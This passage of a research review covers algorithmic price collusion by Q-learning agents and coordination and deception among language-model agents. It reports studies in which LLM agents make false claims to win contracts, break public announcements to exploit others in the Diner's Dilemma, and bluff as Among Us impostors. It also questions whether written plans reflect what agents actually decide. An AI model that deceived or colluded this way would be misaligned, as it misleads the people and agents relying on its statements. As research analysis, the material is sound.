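Conjeaud and colleagues changed the market rules instead. Their Q-learning agents had memory but did not always update their prices at the same time. After training, the researchers imposed random price cuts and recorded how the agents reacted, then did the same with agents that had hardly trained. A program compared the price paths, allowing for differences in reaction speed, and grouped similar ones without data on which agents had produced them.

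When the agents updated at the same time, the trained agents' reactions formed a distinct group in which a price cut was followed by a return to high prices. When they updated at separate times, this pattern remained if each agent observed its rival's current price, but almost disappeared if each observed only the rival's average price since its own last update.

The comparison with untrained agents makes this stronger evidence than the original price path, because it shows that training produced the pattern. Prices also stayed high where agents could see a rival's move and fell where they could not, as one would expect if retaliation mattered. But knowing the current price might help agents coordinate in other ways. The reported results do not cover price increases or best responses, so agents that lower their prices after any surprise could have produced the same results.

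### What an authority could do

Both sides agree that Q-learning agents in this market end up with high prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that their own agents did so too, and they regard the potential harm to consumers as real. The two sides disagree about why the prices stay high, and the answer affects what a competition authority could usefully do.

If retaliation keeps prices high, an authority could demand a firm's software and test how it responds to a price cut, as Calvano and colleagues suggest. If prices stay high because no program has tried a better policy, that test could mislead, and making the programs explore might help more. Firms may not do this voluntarily. Conjeaud (2026) proved in *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* that, for a class of games, firms always earn more than the competitive profit when they choose how much their memoryless agents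 explore. Separating agents that have trained together would also lower prices, but perhaps not for long, since the agents that Calvano and colleagues re-matched converged again in less than a tenth of the original training time.

These results may not apply to real markets. Den Boer and colleagues see no immediate cause for alarm, because Q-learning is very slow and a simple alternative can earn more. If prices changed once an hour, a million periods would take 114 years, and Frick's 50,000 periods would take almost six.

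Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations after many of them adopted pricing software. Frick reports that average margins rose by almost a third when a station's nearby competitors had also adopted it, and did not change significantly when the station was alone in using it. Both explanations predict this, since retaliation and linked errors each require two programs that learn. Researchers would need the software itself to tell the two explanations apart, because sales records contain the prices the programs set but not those they would have set if a competitor had acted differently.

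## Groups of language-model agents: coordination, transcripts and stated plans

A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, can write out a plan before it acts and tell other agents what it will do. A group of them therefore leaves a much fuller record than two pricing programs, but its behaviour is harder to trace to a cause. Most agents in the earlier experiments started with random networks or simple tables, so their habits had to come from training in the game. A language model's habits may instead come from the vast amount of human writing it has already learned from, which includes accounts of bargaining, bluffing and the Prisoner's Dilemma.

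A pattern in a group of language models can have three sources:

- Pretraining on human text, along with any further training by the developer before the experiment.
- The prompt, which is the text that tells each agent the rules, its role and sometimes how to think.
- Interaction. Researchers can train the models on the rewards they earn together, which changes their networks. More often the networks stay fixed, and software adds the results of past rounds to each agent's prompt.

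The same network can behave very differently when its prompt changes. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99.1 per cent of the time in a social dilemma when its prompt covered one past round, but 25.3 per cent when it covered 80. Another model, Gemma-3-12B, almost always cooperated. A longer history also makes the prompt longer, so these figures alone don't show that GPT-OSS-20B was responding to its partners.

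### Where does a shared name come from?

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had 24 copies of a model play a naming game. Software repeatedly drew two agents at random, and each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained points if they matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent's prompt listed its last five interactions and described a game between two players, without mentioning a larger group. With three of the four models tested, the whole group agreed on one letter within about 15 rounds.

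In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) object that the models may have been reproducing a result from their training data. They gave the rules to 14 models. Most identified the game as a coordination game and recommended repeating a choice that had worked, and many predicted that the players would converge.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) point out in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that the models believed they had a single opponent. If every agent stuck to its first successful letter, different pairs would settle on different letters and the group would never agree.

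A version with only two names supports the reply. In their second interaction, agents repeated a successful name 99.4 per cent of the time and switched after a failure 97.3 per cent of the time. If they always followed that rule, a matching pair would keep its name and a mismatched pair would swap names, so the number of agents using each name would never change. To agree, the agents must have used more of their history than the last result. That doesn't rule out some other habit from pretraining, such as following the majority.

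Pretraining probably helps to decide which name wins. Agents with no history showed no preference between the two names, yet groups favoured one of them, a "collective bias" that Flint Ashery and colleagues attribute to the interaction. But after one pair of failures, agents chose the name M 84.8 per cent of the time, while after the same history with M and Q swapped, they chose Q only 45.1 per cent of the time. A single agent given those histories would show the same preference, which the interaction brought out by supplying them.

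The best evidence that agents respond to one another comes from an intervention. After a group had agreed on a name, the researchers added agents that always used the other name. When this minority was large enough, the rest of the group switched to that name, which would not have happened if the agents had been reciting a fixed outcome.

Comparing agents before and after they interact can also weaken a claim about learning. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents competed for contracts, reviewed what had happened and rewrote their own instructions. In the version that permitted deception, one model's win rate rose from 12 to 56 per cent. Ying and colleagues conclude that deception emerged as an evolutionarily stable strategy. But bidders who submitted a single proposal already made at least one false claim in 84 to 94 per cent of sessions before any rewriting, with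 prompts that did not mention deception. The rewriting may have made the false claims more persuasive. Agents also rewrote their instructions only once, which is not enough to show that a strategy is stable.

### Training language models together

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) changed the networks. They used three games: a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the moves renamed A and B, a game of dividing hats, books and balls, and a new game called Trust-and-Split.

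In Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins in each round. Each privately receives rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends a message, and then both state how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, they receive coins in proportion to their requests. When both always ask for all ten, each gets five, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, so each player averages 27.5 points per round over many rounds. If the player with the losing hand always asks for none, the other earns 100, and each averages 50.

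The researchers added a small set of weights to several openly available models and trained those weights through self-play. In their basic method, agents play several games from the same starting conditions, and training makes an agent's choices more likely if they led to higher returns than in the other games. All the models ended up greedy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, their rewards started above the level for mutual defection and gradually fell to it. In Trust-and-Split, agents told each other their hands honestly and then asked for all the coins.

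The comparison with the untrained model is good evidence that training caused the change. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that renaming moves hides a familiar game from a model, but that matters less here because the model had read the same texts before and after training. In a further control, agents trained on the sum of both players' rewards averaged 49.9 points, so training together did not by itself make the agents greedy. In the two dividing games, however, some models earned little from the start, so training had little cooperation to remove.

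Piche and colleagues then tried a method called Advantage Alignment. An action's advantage, A, is how much better it turned out than average. Ordinary training reinforces agent 1's action at step t in proportion to its own advantage, A¹ₜ. The new method uses

A¹ₜ + βγ A²ₜ Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A¹ₖ,

where the sum covers earlier steps k, A² is the partner's advantage, γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the extra term. Suppose β and γ are 1, and a move costs the agent one point of advantage but gives its partner one. If the agent's earlier advantages add up to 2, the total is −1 + 2 = 1, and training reinforces the generous move. If they add up to −2, the total is −3, and training discourages it.

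With this method, agents averaged 41.6 points against copies of themselves in Trust-and-Split, over eight seeds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they cooperated with cooperators and stopped cooperating with constant defectors after the first round. With β set to zero, agents became greedy again in all three seeds tested. An untrained model prompted to return favours did so in the Prisoner's Dilemma but did not cooperate reliably in the other games. The trained agents' reciprocity is hardly emergent, because the training rule comes close to rewarding it directly.

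The researchers also froze the trained agents and let a new learner play against them in Trust-and-Split, where it learned to cooperate. A learner facing a frozen, untrained GPT-OSS-120B learned to exploit it, sometimes by telling it that scissors beat rock. This test is less strict than the best-response test for pricing agents, since a learner can miss a higher-scoring policy that an exact calculation would find. But greedy agents earned only 30.0 points against the trained agents, less than the 41.6 that the trained agents earned playing together, which also suggests that acting greedily did not improve an agent's score.

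The method was unreliable. Two of the eight seeds ended up greedy, and all three runs with a model from another family broke down into malformed text.

### Ten agents and a hidden number

Most studies of language-model groups involve no such training. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents try to match a hidden number. In each round, every agent guesses a number between 0 and 50, and the group succeeds when the guesses add up to the hidden number. Agents aren't told the size of the group or each other's guesses. The only feedback they receive is whether the total was too high or too low.

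Agents that all reason in the same way will usually fail. If ten agents' guesses must add up to 137, all guessing 13 gives 130 and all guessing 14 gives 140, so the group swings between too low and too high. It needs a mixture, such as seven guesses of 14 and three of 13.

Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The second added an invented character for each agent, such as a Serbian quantum engineer. The third also told agents to consider what others might guess and to complement them. Riedl prompted the agents but did not train them together, and their networks stayed fixed. Each agent's prompt recorded its own past guesses and the group's results.

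Riedl measured synergy and redundancy to find out whether the groups were more than collections of individuals. Two agents that each choose high or low can illustrate both concepts. If both copy the same coin flip and the outcome is whatever they chose, their choices give redundant information about the outcome. If they flip separate coins and the outcome is whether their choices match, the information is synergistic.

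| | Information from agent 1 alone | From agent 2 alone | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied choices | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Separate choices, outcome is a match | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The first case is pure redundancy, because either agent reveals everything. The second is pure synergy, because neither reveals anything until we see both. In general, the information that two agents X₁ and X₂ carry about an outcome Y has four parts:

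I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundancy + unique₁ + unique₂ + synergy.

Riedl classed each guess as relatively high or low and calculated how much synergistic information a pair's current guesses carried about their next ones. Estimates from short recordings tend to be too high, so Riedl used shuffled data as a null model. One shuffle swapped guesses between agents within each round, which kept the group's total but erased individual habits. Another put short blocks of rounds in random order, which broke the link between earlier and later guesses. If the real score is well above the shuffled ones, it depends on whatever the shuffle destroyed. Because all the agents receive the same feedback, they can appear linked without adapting to one another, as chasers following the same prey can. Riedl therefore also subtracted the behaviour of scripted agents that ignored the others as they searched.

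The pair measure showed significant synergy in 37 per cent of groups with the plain prompt, 44 per cent of those with characters and 18 per cent of those with the third prompt. A second measure tested whether the group's error predicted its next error better than the individual guesses together did. About 3.5 per cent of groups passed, fewer than the 5 per cent expected by chance. However, tests that pooled all the groups were positive for both measures.

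Riedl concludes that the third prompt turned groups into integrated, goal-directed units. That conclusion depends heavily on the choice of analysis. When Riedl sorted guesses into three sizes instead of two and subtracted the scripted searchers, only the third prompt showed significant synergy on the pair measure. When Riedl removed straight-line trends instead, the third prompt was the only one that did not show significant synergy. The third prompt also included an instruction for agents to complement one another, so any complementary roles may result from agents following that instruction.

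Across groups, neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but their interaction did (coefficient 0.24, p = 0.014). This fits the game, in which agents have to pursue the same total while guessing differently. But the result is a correlation, since Riedl did not set either quantity directly, and success rates did not differ significantly between the prompts even though the prompts changed how agents coordinated.

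### Should emergence mean synergy?

*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) argues that researchers should call a system's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. This criterion would let researchers test vague claims that a whole exceeds its parts.

A full decomposition is impractical to estimate for six or more agents because the number of terms grows so fast, so Riedl worked with pairs and triplets. The equation above also doesn't determine the values of its four parts. Researchers have to choose a definition of redundancy, and no definition can have all the properties they want.

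The choice of redundancy definition can matter even with two agents. Suppose each agent flips a fair coin to choose high or low, and the outcome is "yes" only if both choose high. Each agent's choice alone gives 0.311 bits of information about the outcome, and the two choices together give 0.811 bits. A common definition sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two individual amounts, 0.311 bits, which leaves 0.5 bits of synergy. If we instead require redundancy to be zero when agents choose independently, synergy falls to 0.189 bits.

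Researchers must also choose the parts, the outcome and the timescale. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge this and recommend checking several choices. They add that the distinction between redundancy and synergy is useful even when nobody can calculate it fully.

More basically, synergy doesn't require a strategy. The agents flipping separate coins have a full bit of synergy, which comes entirely from the rule that defines the outcome. Two agents that always meet at the same place have none, because behaviour that never varies carries no information in this sense. Synergy can help describe how a group's actions combine, but testing whether the agents learned or benefited requires other measures.

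### Announcing one move and making another

Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, categorised the statements in transcripts of 1,100 games of Among Us, in which hidden impostors try to eliminate a crew. Nearly all statements were requests or proposals. Impostors used slightly more denials and explanations than crew members, and preferred vague statements to outright lies. Neither the amount of talk nor the rate of deception reliably predicted who won. Categorising statements doesn't show whether they changed anyone's vote, which requires a listening test.

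Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, collected private plans as well. Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced a move in public, saw all the announcements and then chose its actual move. Shi and colleagues counted a broken announcement as premeditated if the plan had already differed from the announcement. (In games with more than two choices, their formula also counts agents that end up following neither, although their text excludes these.)

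One game was the Diner's Dilemma, in which five diners split a bill equally. An expensive dish gives 10 points of enjoyment and costs 8, while a cheap one gives 5 and costs 2. A diner always does better by ordering the expensive dish, because it adds 5 points of enjoyment and only 6/5 = 1.2 to their share of the bill. But if everyone orders it, each diner earns 2 points, compared with 3 if everyone orders the cheap dish.

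GPT-5.2 agents broke 96.7 per cent of their announcements in this game, and Llama-4-Maverick agents broke 98.4 per cent. Nearly all the breaches by both models matched the agents' private plans. But GPT-5.2 agents announced cheap dishes and ordered expensive ones, earning 2.00 points, whereas Llama agents announced expensive dishes and ordered cheap ones, earning 2.99. Both patterns fit the term "premeditated deception", but only GPT-5.2's breaches exploited anyone who believed the announcements.

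Claude Opus 4.6 broke all its announcements in the first round and 6 per cent in the second. Its earnings stayed at about 2 points, so it had mainly changed its announcements rather than its orders. The network weights were fixed, so the change came from the growing record in the prompt.

When Shi and colleagues put one Llama agent among four Claude agents, Llama earned 0.02 points per round and the Claude agents earned 2.62. The researchers suggest that Llama treats announcements as commitments while the other models do not. The payoffs imply that Llama ordered the cheap dish in about half of those rounds. But among copies of itself, which had all announced expensive dishes, it ordered the cheap one almost every time, so it may tend to order cheaply whatever others say. Changing the announcements Llama reads would help separate these explanations.

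### What a written plan can establish

An agent writes its private plan before seeing anyone's announcement, so the plan helps an observer tell whether a broken announcement was meant to mislead or the agent changed its mind after hearing from the others. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, where everyone suffers unless one player accepts a loss, only 4.5 per cent of GPT-5.2's broken announcements were premeditated, so it seems often to have changed its mind.

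The plan may still not drive the action. Shi and colleagues caution that it is a self-report and may not reflect how the model reaches its decision. A model that would order the expensive dish anyway can write "expensive" in its plan and then order it. Both the plan and the order would then come from the same reading of the payoffs. Similarly, messages in the matrix games predicted an agent's next action but had no use.

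The procedure could also have created some of the premeditation. The planning prompt has separate questions about what the agent will do and what it will say in public, which may suggest that the two can differ. Software then copies the plan into the prompts for the announcement and the final move. An agent may follow the plan because it is in the prompt, and might have acted differently if it had not been asked to plan.

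Because the plan is ordinary text in a prompt, an experimenter can change it without changing the network. After the agent has written its plan and made its announcement, the experimenter could replace the plan with one from another game in which the same model intended the opposite move, leaving the rest of the final prompt unchanged. If the agent switched moves, the written plan would be influencing its choice. If it kept to its original move, the plan would be more like a prediction of the move than a cause of it. A second group should receive a reworded plan with the same intended move, to check whether unfamiliar wording alone changes the choice.

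Deleting the plan would be less informative, because the agent could work out the same move again from the rules. Comparing with a group that never writes plans would instead test whether asking for a plan changes how often agents break promises.
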